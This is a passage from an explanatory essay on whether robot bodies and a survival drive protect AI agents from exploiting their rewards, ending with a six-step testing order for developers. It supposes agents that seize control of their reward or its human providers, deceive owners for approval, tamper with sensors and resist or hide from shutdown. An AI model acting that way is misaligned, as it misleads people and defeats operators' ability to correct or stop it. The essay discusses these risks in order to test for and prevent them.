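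They also expect such agents to be wary of anything irreversible, including gambles with a high reward. That wariness might keep an agent from trying a fake reward even once, if it recognises that the experience could permanently change what it wants. But an agent that values its options might also see secure control over its own reward, or over the people who provide it, as a way to keep more options open.

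The threat of bodily failure protects the rewards that keep a robot's body working, but does little to protect others, such as rewards for its owner's approval. Even an agent that foresees its death and wants to avoid it has no reason to give up exploits that don't harm its body. For example, a robot could recharge every night, maintain its joints and spend its days deceiving its owner for approval.

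### What a body may cost

If a designer makes death bad for an agent to deter it from exploiting its reward signals, the agent also gains a reason to resist being switched off. Christov-Moore and colleagues acknowledge this risk but argue that a powerful agent with no stake in the world may be more dangerous, and that a vulnerable agent might accept correction more readily because it shares people's priorities. Man and Damasio, as quoted by Science News, think self-protecting robots needn't be a threat if they also have empathy.

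Both replies rely on the social part of the design working. If developers can't yet build a reliable reward for caring about people, adding self-preservation first introduces the risk before the safeguard exists. Even a bodiless AI with long-term goals may resist being switched off, because it can't pursue its goals while it is off. Giving it a body and a built-in drive to survive would add a more direct reason to resist. Developers could try to make the agent fear a breakdown but not a shutdown by its operators, although it would then have to tell the two apart and believe that the operators will restart it unchanged.

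Development also takes longer with a robot, because its trials run in real time. The machines Kiefer has in mind would take even longer to develop, because their knowledge would depend on the particular hardware and nobody could copy it easily and exactly. This would help with reward protection, because if one machine discovered an exploit, its developers couldn't accidentally copy the habit into many others.

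Finally, giving an AI a robot body to protect its reward could make tampering easier, because a robot with hands and tools may be able to reach its own sensors. Engineers can run the reward calculation on a computer in another building, but the readings still have to come from sensors near the robot.

### An order for deciding

These considerations suggest starting with the cheapest option and adding a body only when a test gives a reason to.

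1. Write down each reward and the condition it should track. If none of the conditions concerns the AI's own physical state, start with no body. Change this if the AI needs a reward, such as one for avoiding damage, that has no meaning without a body.

2. Protect the rewards in software. Calculate them in a process the agent can't write to, check them with independent measurements, and put a price on any reset that has to remain available. Then test the agent with as much search power as it will have in use. If reward keeps rising while the independent measure does not, find where the false signal enters. Move on to a simulated body only if the exploit depends on something a body would change, such as free and unlimited attempts.

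3. Compare the simulated body with bodiless agents that lose the same amount of reward at the same moments. Keep the body if agents that have it exploit their rewards clearly less often. If the bodiless agents do equally well, drop it, because it adds complexity without adding protection. If the agents get their reward from errors in the simulated physics, fix the simulator before drawing any conclusion.

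4. Build a robot if the AI has to do physical work, or if the simulator leaves out an effect that matters to the reward. Let it continue learning on the hardware, and keep at least one measuring instrument out of its reach. If that instrument shows that the robot is tampering with its sensors, move them or take away the tools it uses. If it goes on finding new ways to reach them, return to a simulated body.

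5. Before adding a cost for death, measure how the agent responds to being switched off, both in the middle of a task and when its needs are met. Repeat the test after adding the cost. If the agent now delays the shutdown, hides from its operators or avoids the switch, remove the cost and rely on barriers to tampering instead.

6. Test social rewards separately, whatever body the AI has. Record how people rate its behaviour, then tell them everything it did and ask them to rate it again. If the second ratings are much lower, and the gap widens as training continues, the AI is learning to win approval by misleading people. The developer should then change how the AI earns approval, because a better body would not close that gap.
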